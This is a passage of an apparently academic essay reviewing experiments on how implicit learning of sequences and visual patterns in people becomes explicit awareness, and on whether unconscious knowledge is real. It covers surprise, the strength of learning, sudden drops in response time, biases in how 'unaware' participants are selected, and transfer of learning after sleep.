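In 2008, Dennis Rünger and Frensch interrupted people's training on one sequence with a different sequence, random locations or a second task. Lustig reports that only the different sequence increased explicit knowledge. All three changes could have surprised people, but someone who searches during random trials will find nothing, and someone with a second task may have no attention left for searching. This fits the idea that a surprise helps only if there is something to find and the person can look for it.

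Schwager and colleagues tested the effect of a new sequence with 252 people. Participants saw a coloured rectangle above six coloured squares and pressed the key for the square of the same colour. The colours changed unpredictably, but for the last 180 trials the position of the correct square followed a six-item sequence. The groups differed mainly in what they did during the first 300 trials.

Afterwards, participants tried to recite the final sequence with their arms crossed and a pencil in each hand, so they could not type it out and watch their fingers. The researchers counted people as having explicit knowledge if they correctly recited at least four positions in a row, which someone guessing would do less than 3% of the time.

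| First 300 trials | Could report the final sequence | Found it during the last 180 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 20% | 20% |
| The same sequence | 30% | 11% |
| A different sequence | 39% | About 25% |

People who had started with a different sequence had no more practice with the final one than people who had started with random positions, but almost twice as many could report it. Some of them had already discovered the first sequence, though, and all of these people also reported the final one, presumably because they knew to look for another sequence.

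The last column therefore leaves out people who had found a sequence before the last 180 trials. The new sequence still led to more discoveries than continuing with the old one (about 25% compared with 11%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Schwager and colleagues also compared people who met a sequence at the start of the experiment with people who met it after a different one, using only their first 180 trials with it so that both groups had equal practice. Only 10.6% of the first group found the sequence in this time, significantly fewer than in the second. Leaving out the early finders, who were probably the best at noticing patterns, should have made this difference smaller.

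Familiarity with the task may explain part of the result. After 300 trials, matching colours takes less effort, which leaves people more attention for noticing a sequence. This could also be why people who started with random positions found the sequence about twice as often in their first 180 trials with it as people who had it from the start. Familiarity does not explain why a new sequence helped more than continuing with an old one, since both groups had practised the task equally.

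The researchers also tried to surprise some participants by occasionally shortening the pause between trials. This made no reliable difference, although they had chosen the version of the change that people noticed most often in the pilot test.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether the strength of implicit knowledge matters. Among people who could not report the sequence, those who had practised it from the start improved about as much as those who had begun with random positions. Their implicit knowledge must have been modest. Schwager and colleagues accept that strength might matter after much longer training.

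### The same trials in a different order

In *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge*, Sarah Esser and Haider tried to match strength more closely. About half the trials followed a six-item sequence and the rest were random. One group did the two kinds of trial in separate blocks, and the other did them mixed together. Esser and Haider expected people to notice the task becoming easier and harder only if the trials came in blocks.

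The first experiment, with 120 students, tested whether the groups learned the same amount. The blocks were 22 trials long. Afterwards, half the students predicted some of the positions and bet on their predictions. The blocked group predicted 29% correctly and the mixed group 26%, both somewhat above the 20% expected from guessing. Neither group bet more often on correct predictions than on wrong ones. The other students continued the task, and both groups slowed down by a similar amount when the sequence was absent.

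In the second experiment, 60 students compared short runs of regular and random trials and said which felt more fluent. The blocked group chose the regular run 64% of the time and the mixed group 49%.

The third experiment, with 64 students, used blocks of 88 trials to give people enough time to find the sequence. The blocked group now predicted 41% of the positions correctly, compared with 23% for the mixed group. The blocked group bet high on 66% of their correct predictions but only 48% of their wrong ones, while the mixed group bet high equally often on both. So the blocked group had more explicit knowledge, even though both groups had seen the same number of regular trials.

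Esser and Haider concluded that strength could not easily explain the difference in awareness. But the test of equal learning used blocks of 22 trials, and the difference appeared with blocks of 88. They could not use the third experiment to show that implicit knowledge was equal, because explicit knowledge also improves predictions. In the last block of that experiment, the blocked group was 80 milliseconds faster on regular trials than on random ones, while the mixed group was only 22 milliseconds faster.

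The learning rule for the two lights shows how the order of trials could affect strength. Suppose that each regular transition closes a fifth of the gap between a weight and 1, and that each irregular transition closes a fifth of the gap between the weight and 0. If equal numbers of both are mixed together, the weight fluctuates around 0.5. If they come in blocks, the weight rises during a regular block and falls during a random one. After many blocks in which the transition occurs *n* times each, its highest value is

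1 / (1 + 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>)

A given transition occurs about four times in a regular block of 22 trials and about fifteen times in one of 88. Its weight therefore peaks at about 0.71 in the shorter blocks and 0.97 in the longer ones, although the average is 0.5 in every case. If people became aware of a transition when its weight passed 0.8, they would become aware only with the longer blocks, as in the experiments.

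This explanation requires fast learning. If each trial closed only a fiftieth of the gap, the peak with the longer blocks would be about 0.58, hardly more than the average. Nobody knows which learning rate is closer to the students' own, so the experiments do not show that the strongest associations were equal.

The order also affects how easy the sequence is to find and remember, so perhaps both groups searched for it but only the blocked group could find it. Esser and Haider considered this unlikely, partly because the mixed group showed no sign of discovering the sequence during the prediction test, which contained only regular trials.

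Barth and colleagues provide a reason to take this possibility seriously. They told some participants the exact sequence before the task, so these people did not need a surprise to become aware of it. Afterwards, these participants could choose the next position correctly 77% of the time if regular and random trials had come in separate blocks, but only 38% of the time if the trials had been mixed, with 60% regular and the rest irregular. Only 12 of the 26 people in this mixed group believed that their condition had included a sequence. If people lose track of a sequence they have been told, mixing the trials could also prevent them from keeping one they have begun to discover. Esser and Haider's results may therefore reflect how hard mixed trials are to understand as well as how little surprise they cause.

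### Equal learning in virtual reality and on a screen

Jaap, Maack and colleagues (2022), in *Enriched environments enhance the development of explicit memory*, tried another way to compare awareness after equal learning. Their participants responded to alternating sights and sounds that usually followed an eight-item sequence. One group did this in virtual reality, where the sights were landscapes such as a forest or a desert. Two other groups saw coloured squares on a screen, one for 260 trials and the other for 520.

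The virtual reality group had the same number of trials as the longer screen group. All three groups later matched sights with neighbouring sounds about equally well, but differed in how often they were sure of their correct answers.

| Group | Correct answers | Correct and sure |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, 520 trials | 56% | 37% |
| Screen, 260 trials | 60% | 14% |
| Screen, 520 trials | 57% | 5% |

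If these figures measure explicit knowledge, doubling the practice on a screen reduced it, whereas the strength hypothesis predicts an increase. The result also conflicts with one version of the surprise hypothesis. Jaap and colleagues had expected responses on the screen to be more fluent, which should have made people there more likely to notice unexpected fluency and search for its cause. They suggest instead that virtual reality increased attention and motivation.

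The evidence for equal learning is weak. Each item had two neighbours in the sequence, and the researchers accepted either as correct. With four options, guessing would give about 50%, and no group scored far above that. The virtual reality group may also just have been more willing to say "sure". To show that they had more conscious knowledge, one would need to know how often they were sure of wrong answers.

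### The sudden drop in response times

People who discover a sequence often become much faster within a few trials. Someone who has been taking about 450 milliseconds to match colours may then need less than 350, which is hard to do with six squares to choose from without knowing which one comes next. Researchers have used this drop in response time to estimate when people become aware of the sequence.

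To find the drop in response times, Schwager and colleagues replaced individual times with the median of five in a row, so that a single lucky response would not count. They then replaced each median with the lowest one reached so far. For example, medians of 470, 455, 462 and 340 milliseconds would become 470, 455, 455 and 340. The drop was the point at which this value fell below 350 milliseconds, or below 400 for people who had begun with random positions.

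The drop corresponds fairly well to explicit knowledge. In the two groups that began with random positions, 15 of the 20 people who could report the sequence showed a drop. Schwager and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which everyone interrupted immediately after a drop could name the regularity. People without a drop could not name it even after the longest training.

Michael Rose and colleagues in 2010, and Jan Wessel and colleagues in 2012, used brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to look for changes around the time of the drop. According to Lustig, activity increased, and fast rhythms in distant parts of the brain became more closely coordinated. According to *The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge*, this coordination was between the right prefrontal area, at the front of the brain, and the visual areas at the back. Rose and colleagues also found more activity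 in the middle of the prefrontal cortex just before the drop.

These changes might be part of becoming aware. According to Barth and colleagues, Rose, Wessel and their colleagues interpreted them as increased processing of errors, which could be the surprise that leads to awareness. But the researchers timed their measurements by the drop, so they could include only people who showed one. Lustig points out that the changes could equally reflect a decision to start using knowledge the person already had.

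Lustig, Esser and Haider therefore made the drop harder to produce and tested whether this also reduced awareness. Their participants caught a cartoon mouse that appeared in one of six squares, following a repeating sequence. They had to press the key within half a second of its appearance, and earlier presses did not count. The mouse appeared either 200 or 800 milliseconds after the squares. For one group, the short and long waits came in separate blocks, so people could prepare and time their responses correctly. For the other group, the waits changed unpredictably.

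Thirty-nine of the 54 people with predictable waits showed a drop, compared with 26 of the 62 with unpredictable waits. But the groups hardly differed in awareness. Judging by their predictions and bets, 37 of the 54 and 38 of the 62 had mainly explicit knowledge, and both groups predicted about three quarters of the positions correctly. Of the 36 people with unpredictable waits who never showed a drop, 17 still had mainly explicit knowledge.

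These results show that people can become aware without first showing a drop. The researchers tested awareness only after training, so they could not tell when it began. Unpredictable waits could also have made response times too variable for them to detect some drops. Lustig replies that in both groups, people with a drop became faster than those without one, which suggests that the method worked in both. She adds that Rose and colleagues interrupted people during training and found that three fast responses in a row, just before the drop, already indicated explicit knowledge.

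Barth and colleagues (2025) offer further evidence that the drop results from awareness. In fully regular blocks, people who had been told the sequence responded faster than people who had not. In the mixed order, those who had been told were not significantly faster, and they made more errors on irregular trials, perhaps because they were trying to use what they knew. Knowing the sequence therefore makes people much faster only if they can rely on it.

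To find out how people became faster, Barth and colleagues fitted the response times and errors with a mathematical model in which evidence for a response builds up until it reaches a threshold. The model separately estimates how far people lean towards a response before the stimulus appears, how quickly they then gather evidence, how much evidence they require, and how long they need for perception and movement.

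People who learned implicitly in the mixed order leaned towards the regular response and gathered evidence for it faster. By contrast, people who knew the sequence and worked on regular blocks had almost chosen their response before the stimulus appeared, and they spent far less time on perception and movement. They were apparently carrying out a plan and using the stimulus mainly as a signal to respond.

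The drop is thus better evidence that someone has started using their knowledge than that they have just acquired it. This complicates the results of Schwager and colleagues, who relied mainly on the drop, together with interviews, to decide who had found a sequence early. If they missed someone who had found the first sequence but was not yet using it, that person would have known to look for the second and would have counted as a new discovery. Even a few such people could account for much of the difference between 25% and 11%.

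### Sudden changes from gradual learning

The abruptness of the drop does not rule out gradual learning, as McClelland's balance-scale network showed.

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people more closely. Both made decisions about what they saw, and both could do the task more efficiently by using a hidden regularity. Only some people discovered it, usually after a delay, and their behaviour then changed abruptly. The networks learned only by small corrections to their connections, at a constant rate, but some of them also switched suddenly after a delay, and others never did.

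In these networks, a gate controlled how much influence each kind of input had, and training penalised open gates. A network could therefore learn something about the regularity while a nearly closed gate kept that knowledge from affecting its responses. Random noise during learning helped to open the gate in some networks.

A simpler example shows why a gate can make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose that a network's use of a regularity is a gate *g* multiplied by a weight *w*, and that full use corresponds to 1. On each step, the learning procedure makes these two corrections at once:

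*g* ← *g* + 0.05*w*(1 − *gw*)

*w* ← *w* + 0.05*g*(1 − *gw*)

If both start at 0.001, they grow slowly at first because the correction to each depends on the size of the other. Their product stays below 0.1 for about 120 steps, then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 45 more. An observer who saw only the network's responses would notice little change for a long time and then rapid improvement, although the same rule applied throughout.

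Suddenness alone therefore does not show that people have a separate system for explicit learning or that they searched for a rule. But Löwe and colleagues' networks do not show that strength is enough for awareness either. The networks changed how they responded, but they did not need to represent the regularity as a fact or to represent that they knew it. They explain the abrupt change in behaviour, which the response-time evidence suggests is distinct from becoming aware.

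### Intuitions before explicit knowledge

If awareness grows gradually, people might go through a stage of half-knowing before they can report a pattern. Weinberger and Green (2022), in *Dynamic development of intuitions and explicit knowledge during implicit learning*, looked for such a stage. They gave participants initial training, then told them that the targets would sometimes follow a pattern and sometimes appear at random. Participants then completed ten blocks of 105 targets, half of them patterned. They could stop at any time to report an intuition that there was or was not a pattern, or that they clearly knew.

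The 121 people in the main analysis reported intuitions after about 65 targets on average and explicit knowledge after about 87. These participants might have assumed that intuitions should come first, so Weinberger and Green ran a further test with 42 people. At first, half knew only about reporting intuitions and the other half only about reporting explicit knowledge. Intuitions still came earlier, after about 50 targets, compared with 68 for explicit knowledge.

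People with more accurate intuitions also made more accurate explicit reports, with a correlation of 0.28. Those whose intuitions came earlier could recall more of the patterns (the correlation between recall and the time of the first intuition was −0.31). Both relationships are modest. Even in the stronger one, one measure accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the other.

This sequence fits the view that awareness depends on strength. If evidence for a pattern builds up gradually, it will support a hunch before it supports a confident report, and people who gather it faster will tend to do better on both. It is less obvious why someone who discovers a pattern through a sudden search would have an accurate hunch beforehand.

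But Weinberger and Green point out that the hunch could also be what surprises people and makes them search. They had told people to watch for patterns, so nobody needed a surprise to start looking. The intuitions may have come from an incomplete conscious search. Weinberger and Green suggest that these intuitions may be better described as partial explicit knowledge than as a product of implicit learning.

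People who had learned more implicitly did not have more accurate intuitions, which is harder for the strength account to explain. Within the blocks, response times showed learning before both correct and incorrect intuitions, and Weinberger and Green found no reliable difference in its strength. However, their statistical analysis gave almost no support to either a difference or the absence of one, so they may have missed a real relationship. Their learning measure also did not capture a stable individual ability, since people who learned a lot in the initial training were no more likely than others to do so later. The study therefore connects intuitions to explicit knowledge more clearly than it connects either to the strength of implicit learning.

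## Experiments on whether unconscious knowledge exists and what it can do

The experiments on practice and surprise assume that people can know something before they are aware of it. If people were aware of everything that guides their behaviour, no knowledge would be only in the system, and there would be no need to explain how such knowledge becomes available. The psychologist David Shanks and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that most of the evidence for unconscious knowledge comes from poor tests of awareness.

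### What a fair test requires

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two requirements for a test of conscious knowledge. The information criterion requires the test to ask about the information that actually improved the person's performance. The sensitivity criterion requires it to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the measure of performance does.

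They applied both to a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, in which a target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, in series of seven trials. Its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on the seventh. Over thousands of series, people got faster at finding the seventh target and slowed down when the rules changed, but none could state a rule.

Participants did not need to know a whole rule to become faster. For example, after a target in quadrant A on the sixth trial, the next target was twice as likely to appear in A or D as in B or C. Someone who noticed this could have used it to respond faster, but Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could report all four positions and the one that followed. The test was also insensitive because people had to recall the rules without the screen, keys or pace of the task to remind them,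 and people often recognise things they cannot recall.

Shanks and St. John made similar criticisms of other experiments, including those on artificial grammars, and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. They also gave little weight to evidence from amnesic patients, because researchers had not directly examined what the patients were aware of while learning. This objection matters less for the present question. If patients are still fast a week later and a sensitive test confirms that they cannot access what they learned, they have knowledge that is inaccessible to them now, even if they were aware of it when they learned it.

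Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, added that a test should be reliable and come as soon as possible after the behaviour. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the research they reviewed. In one well-known experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to take the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality. Newell and Shanks suggest that people looked from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Quality would then have been their real reason, and position would have affected only the order in which they compared the pairs.

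Asking people sooner can increase the awareness it is meant to measure. In an experiment by Baeyens and colleagues, people seemed to be aware of 18% of the relationships between stimuli when they were tested only afterwards, but of 77% when they also answered questions during learning. They had apparently learned from the questions what to look for.

### A game with a hidden rule

Tran and Pashler (2017), in *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition*, designed a computer game so that knowledge would change what players chose to do as well as how fast they did it. A cartoon demon stayed at the bottom of the screen until the player clicked on it, then moved up behind a V-shaped barrier. Three seconds later it came out on the left or right, moving fast. The player scored a point by clicking on it again before it left the screen.

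For some players, demons with long horns always went left and demons with short horns always went right. A player who knew this could move the cursor to the correct side and wait. Everyone had up to six blocks of 30 attempts and could leave early after completing a block without a miss.

Twenty-six players played with the rule in place but received no hint about it. Afterwards, 13 could describe the rule, 11 could not, and two gave answers that were hard to classify. All 13 who could describe it had completed a perfect block. Only one of the 11 who could not had done so, about the same proportion as in a control group whose demons moved at random (2 of 21). On average, the 11 also scored no better than the control group.

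The second experiment was larger, and its task was harder. The size of the demon's eyes now predicted its direction, and players had half a second to click on it. Of the 100 students who played with this rule, 40 mentioned the eyes when asked for their hunches. The other 60 again scored no better than 100 control players. Tran and Pashler also recorded where the cursor was just before the demon reappeared, since this might reveal a tendency too weak to improve the score. In the last two blocks, the unaware players showed no reliable preference for the correct side.

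An insensitive test can't easily explain these results. If the interviews had missed some conscious knowledge, the players classified as unaware should have done better than the control group.

It is less clear whether awareness came before or after good performance. In the five attempts before their first convincing run of five successes, players scored only 44% of the time in the first experiment and 40% in the second. Tran and Pashler concluded that mastery came suddenly. But someone who scores on half of all attempts has about a 37% chance of such a run within a single block of 30, so some of the runs may have been luck. In the five attempts before their last miss, players scored 76% and 72% of the time. The last miss may have come after the discovery, though, since people who know the rule can still click too slowly. Tran and Pashler accept that information could have built up unconsciously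 and led to awareness once the predictions were good enough.

Other research also connects awareness with changes in what people choose to do. *When Money Is Not Enough* (2014) reports that people had to be aware of which aspect of their arm movements mattered in order to learn from rewards. In *Prediction during statistical learning, and implications for the implicit/explicit divide* (2012), people with more explicit knowledge of a sequence more often moved towards the next stimulus before it appeared.

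The game does not show that all useful knowledge is conscious, because its rule was perfectly reliable and easy to put into words, and players had at most 180 attempts. Tran and Pashler suggest that learning in reaction time tasks may stay within the systems for perception and movement, where it can speed up a response without changing a strategy. Similarly, in *The relation between implicit statistical learning and proactivity as revealed by EEG*, people who were unaware that certain cues predicted a target did not respond to it any faster. But predictable targets produced more activity in visual areas of their brains than random ones, so they had evidently learned something, even though it did not help them in the task.

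### How selecting "unaware" people can mislead

Many researchers exclude participants who show explicit knowledge. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that this can create the appearance of unconscious knowledge where there is none.

Suppose 100 people have consciously learned a sequence, which makes each of them 60 milliseconds faster, and another 100 have learned nothing. Nobody has any unconscious knowledge. The experimenter tests awareness with four questions, each with two possible answers. People who know the sequence get each question right 75% of the time, while the others guess and are right 50% of the time. The experimenter counts anyone with two or fewer correct answers as unaware.

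About 69 of the people who learned nothing will fall into this group, but so will about 26 of those who know the sequence. The average benefit in the "unaware" group is then

(26 × 60 + 69 × 0) / 95 ≈ 16 milliseconds

Regression to the mean could lead the experimenter to mistake this for unconscious learning. If the same 95 people answered four new questions, their average score would rise from about 1.5 to 2.3, close to the average of 2.5 for all 200 people. People with very low scores on an unreliable test have, on average, been unlucky, and they usually won't be as unlucky again.

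Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness scores had a correlation of 0.28 with their performance. The average performance score was 101, which could stand for milliseconds of benefit, and people with awareness scores of zero or below still averaged 64. If *z* is a person's distance from the average in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation, the expected relationship is

*z*<sub>performance</sub> = *r* × *z*<sub>awareness</sub>

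People who are 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should therefore be only about 0.36 below average in performance. Two unreliable measures of the same knowledge would also correlate weakly, so a weak correlation doesn't by itself show that awareness and performance depend on different knowledge.

Small studies make the problem worse because they can easily miss awareness. Shanks describes an analysis of 67 experiments on contextual cueing, in which people find a target faster when the arrangement of objects around it repeats. None of the experiments had found significant awareness of the repeated arrangements, but the combined results showed a small amount (0.16 standard deviations). On average, the tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness. Shanks concludes that the learning was conscious, but the analysis shows only that some participants knew something about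 the arrangements. This knowledge might not account for all the learning.

### The defenders' replies

Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the mean does not explain away nonconscious processing*, argue from simulations that Shanks overestimates the size of the artefact. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them from the sceptical side. The size of the artefact depends largely on how reliable the awareness test is. If the test in the example had sixteen questions instead of four, and the limit were eight correct answers instead of two, the false benefit would fall from 16 milliseconds to less than 3.

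Another remedy is to require positive evidence that a person is unaware. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the person knows nothing and that the person knows something. Someone who answers two of four questions correctly would not count as unaware by this standard, because four questions are too few to distinguish the two hypotheses.

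Costea, Jurchiș and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit and explicit learning of socio-emotional information in a dynamic interaction*, defend asking people about their knowledge after every response, before they have time to forget. They also object to tests that count every correct answer as conscious knowledge, because people can answer correctly while sincerely reporting that they know nothing. Such tests would rule out unconscious knowledge by definition.

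In 2026, Weng and colleagues ran rhythm experiments that found mostly implicit knowledge and met several of the sceptics' requirements. The test used durations like those in the task, and people answered a question about each judgement immediately, with the definitions of the possible answers kept on the screen. People learned the rhythm even when only the visible durations followed it and the timing of their keypresses was irregular. But some of the intuitions they reported may have been faint memories.

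The strongest reply avoids selecting unaware people. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) agree with Shanks that researchers should abandon this practice, although most of the 32 researchers who wrote a recent set of recommendations had accepted it. Schmidt and colleagues show that people can distinguish stimuli quite well even on trials where they report seeing nothing. They recommend looking instead for cases in which the same change in a stimulus has opposite effects on awareness and behaviour.

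In one example, an illusion made one patch look lighter than another, but the lighter-looking patch influenced people's next response as if it were the darker one. An insensitive test of awareness would not explain this reversal, because it could at most have missed the difference between the patches. This is good evidence that information can guide behaviour without matching what people consciously see. However, the example concerns perception, and people could see both patches.

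Sher and Winkielman (2014) add that an unconscious influence is a gap between what people know and what they can report about it. If knowing and reporting depend on different processes, as in Cleeremans's pairs of networks, one would expect the reporting process to miss things sometimes. This makes unconscious knowledge plausible even before the experimental evidence is considered, but experiments still have to show how common it is. Shanks and Newell, responding to their critics, deny that researchers should have to prove that influences are conscious.

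Shanks and St. John themselves accepted in 1994 that opposite effects would be better evidence for separate kinds of learning. They knew of only one learning experiment that came close to showing such effects, and Green and Shanks had failed to repeat its results.

### Carrying a structure over to new shapes

Garber and Fiser (2025), in *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, found opposite effects in people who became aware of a pattern and people who did not. Participants watched 160 scenes, each showing abstract black shapes on a three-by-three grid. The shapes always came in fixed pairs, but nothing separated one pair from the next, so people could learn the pairs only by seeing which shapes kept appearing together.

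In this first phase, all six pairs were horizontal for half the participants, with one shape beside the other, and vertical for the rest. After a break, everyone watched scenes made of new shapes that formed two horizontal and two vertical pairs. The experimenters then showed them real pairs and false ones and asked which felt more familiar, a test on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

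Finally, participants said what they thought the experiment was about and whether they had noticed any regularities. Garber and Fiser counted people as explicit learners if they mentioned recurring pairs. For example, one wrote, "I noticed the same two shapes were always together." Garber and Fiser excluded the few who also mentioned that the pairs were all horizontal or all vertical, so the remaining explicit learners knew about the pairs but had not reported their shared orientation.

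The table shows how often people recognised the new pairs. "Same direction" means the direction of all the pairs in the first phase.

| Break | Learners | Number of people | Same direction | Other direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Explicit | 34 | 67.6% | 58.1% |
| | Implicit | 192 | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| 12 hours, with sleep | Explicit | 21 | 66.7% | 51.2% |
| | Implicit | 140 | 58.8% | 46.8% |
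| 12 hours, awake | Explicit | 20 | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| | Implicit | 150 | 51.8% | 52.8% |

After two minutes, the explicit learners recognised new pairs in the familiar direction. The implicit learners had also learned the first set of pairs, recognising 55% of them, but of the new pairs they learned only those in the other direction. Garber and Fiser think the old pairs interfered with new ones that resembled them. They found the same reversal in 212 implicit learners when they used two diagonal directions (50.1% for the same direction and 57.1% for the other).

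After a night's sleep, the implicit learners showed the pattern that explicit learners had shown immediately. The pattern also appeared when the break lasted 24 hours and included sleep, so the time of day of the test does not explain the change. After 12 hours awake, the implicit learners learned neither kind of pair reliably.

The evidence that sleep itself was responsible is weaker than this suggests. Both groups that slept differed significantly from the group with a two-minute break, but neither differed significantly from the group that stayed awake. Garber and Fiser also ran the experiments one after another, without randomly assigning people to the different breaks or preregistering their plans. After looking at the data, they decided to analyse only the first eight test trials with new pairs, because later answers seemed to depend on earlier ones.

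### Awareness or amount of knowledge

Explicit learners had also recognised more of the first set of pairs than implicit learners (68% compared with 55%), so the amount they had learned might explain the transfer. To check this, Garber and Fiser selected implicit learners whose scores matched those of the explicit learners. After two minutes, these implicit learners still learned new pairs better in the other direction.

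But this is another selection based on an unreliable test. The implicit learners' scores had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and guessing on 24 trials would by itself produce about 10. People selected from this group for scoring 68% would therefore score only about

55 + (1 − 10² / 15²) × (68 − 55) ≈ 62%

if they took an equivalent test again. The matched groups probably did not know equal amounts. Even so, the selected people knew more than the average implicit learner and showed no sign of moving towards the explicit learners' pattern, which counts against the idea that transfer depends only on how much people know.

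The questions at the end required people to recall the pairs without seeing them, so they would not satisfy Shanks and St. John. Some implicit learners may have been aware of pairs that they did not mention. But this could not easily explain the reversal after two minutes, because including such people would have made the implicit group's results more like those of the explicit learners.

It is a more serious possibility after sleep, when the two groups did look alike. If truly unaware people scored 50% on new pairs in the familiar direction, and hidden explicit learners scored 66.7% like the other explicit learners who had slept, just over half of the 140 implicit learners would have to be hidden explicit learners to produce an average of 58.8%. This seems unlikely, especially as people who had slept were no more likely to report pairs than people who had waited two minutes (13% compared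 with 15%).

### What explicit knowledge adds

In another experiment, Garber and Fiser told 36 people before the first phase that each shape would appear with a particular partner. After a two-minute break, these people recognised 72.9% of the new pairs in the familiar direction and 52.8% of the others. Among people who had discovered the pairs on their own, the same difference was statistically significant only when Garber and Fiser combined several experiments. The instruction may have helped partly by making people search for pairs, but the result shows that people do not need to be unusually observant to transfer their knowledge immediately.

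Explicit knowledge thus seems to shorten the time before people can use what they have learned. In Tran and Pashler's game, it also coincided with a new strategy of waiting for the demon where it would come out. Neither experiment shows that awareness is needed for every new use of what people have learned.

The implicit learners' knowledge carried over to entirely new shapes. Within minutes it interfered with learning them, and after sleep it helped. The claim that knowledge in the system stays tied to its original use is therefore too strong. But the new use was very close to the old one. People were still watching shapes on a grid and picking up pairs, and the experiment did not require them to use the direction of the pairs for a different purpose.

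Garber and Fiser suggest that sleep leads to an internal redescription, in which the brain starts to represent direction separately from the particular pairs. This would resemble Karmiloff-Smith's first explicit level, at which knowledge becomes more flexible without becoming reportable. The explicit learners also carried over a direction they had not reported, which is further evidence for this interpretation.

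A simpler explanation is that people had acquired a habit of grouping shapes that lie side by side, or one above the other. Ordinary changes in connection weights could produce this habit. Interference from the old pairs might have hidden it at first, and sleep might only have reduced that interference. In that case, the knowledge would have become more general, but people could still have used it only to see more pairs.
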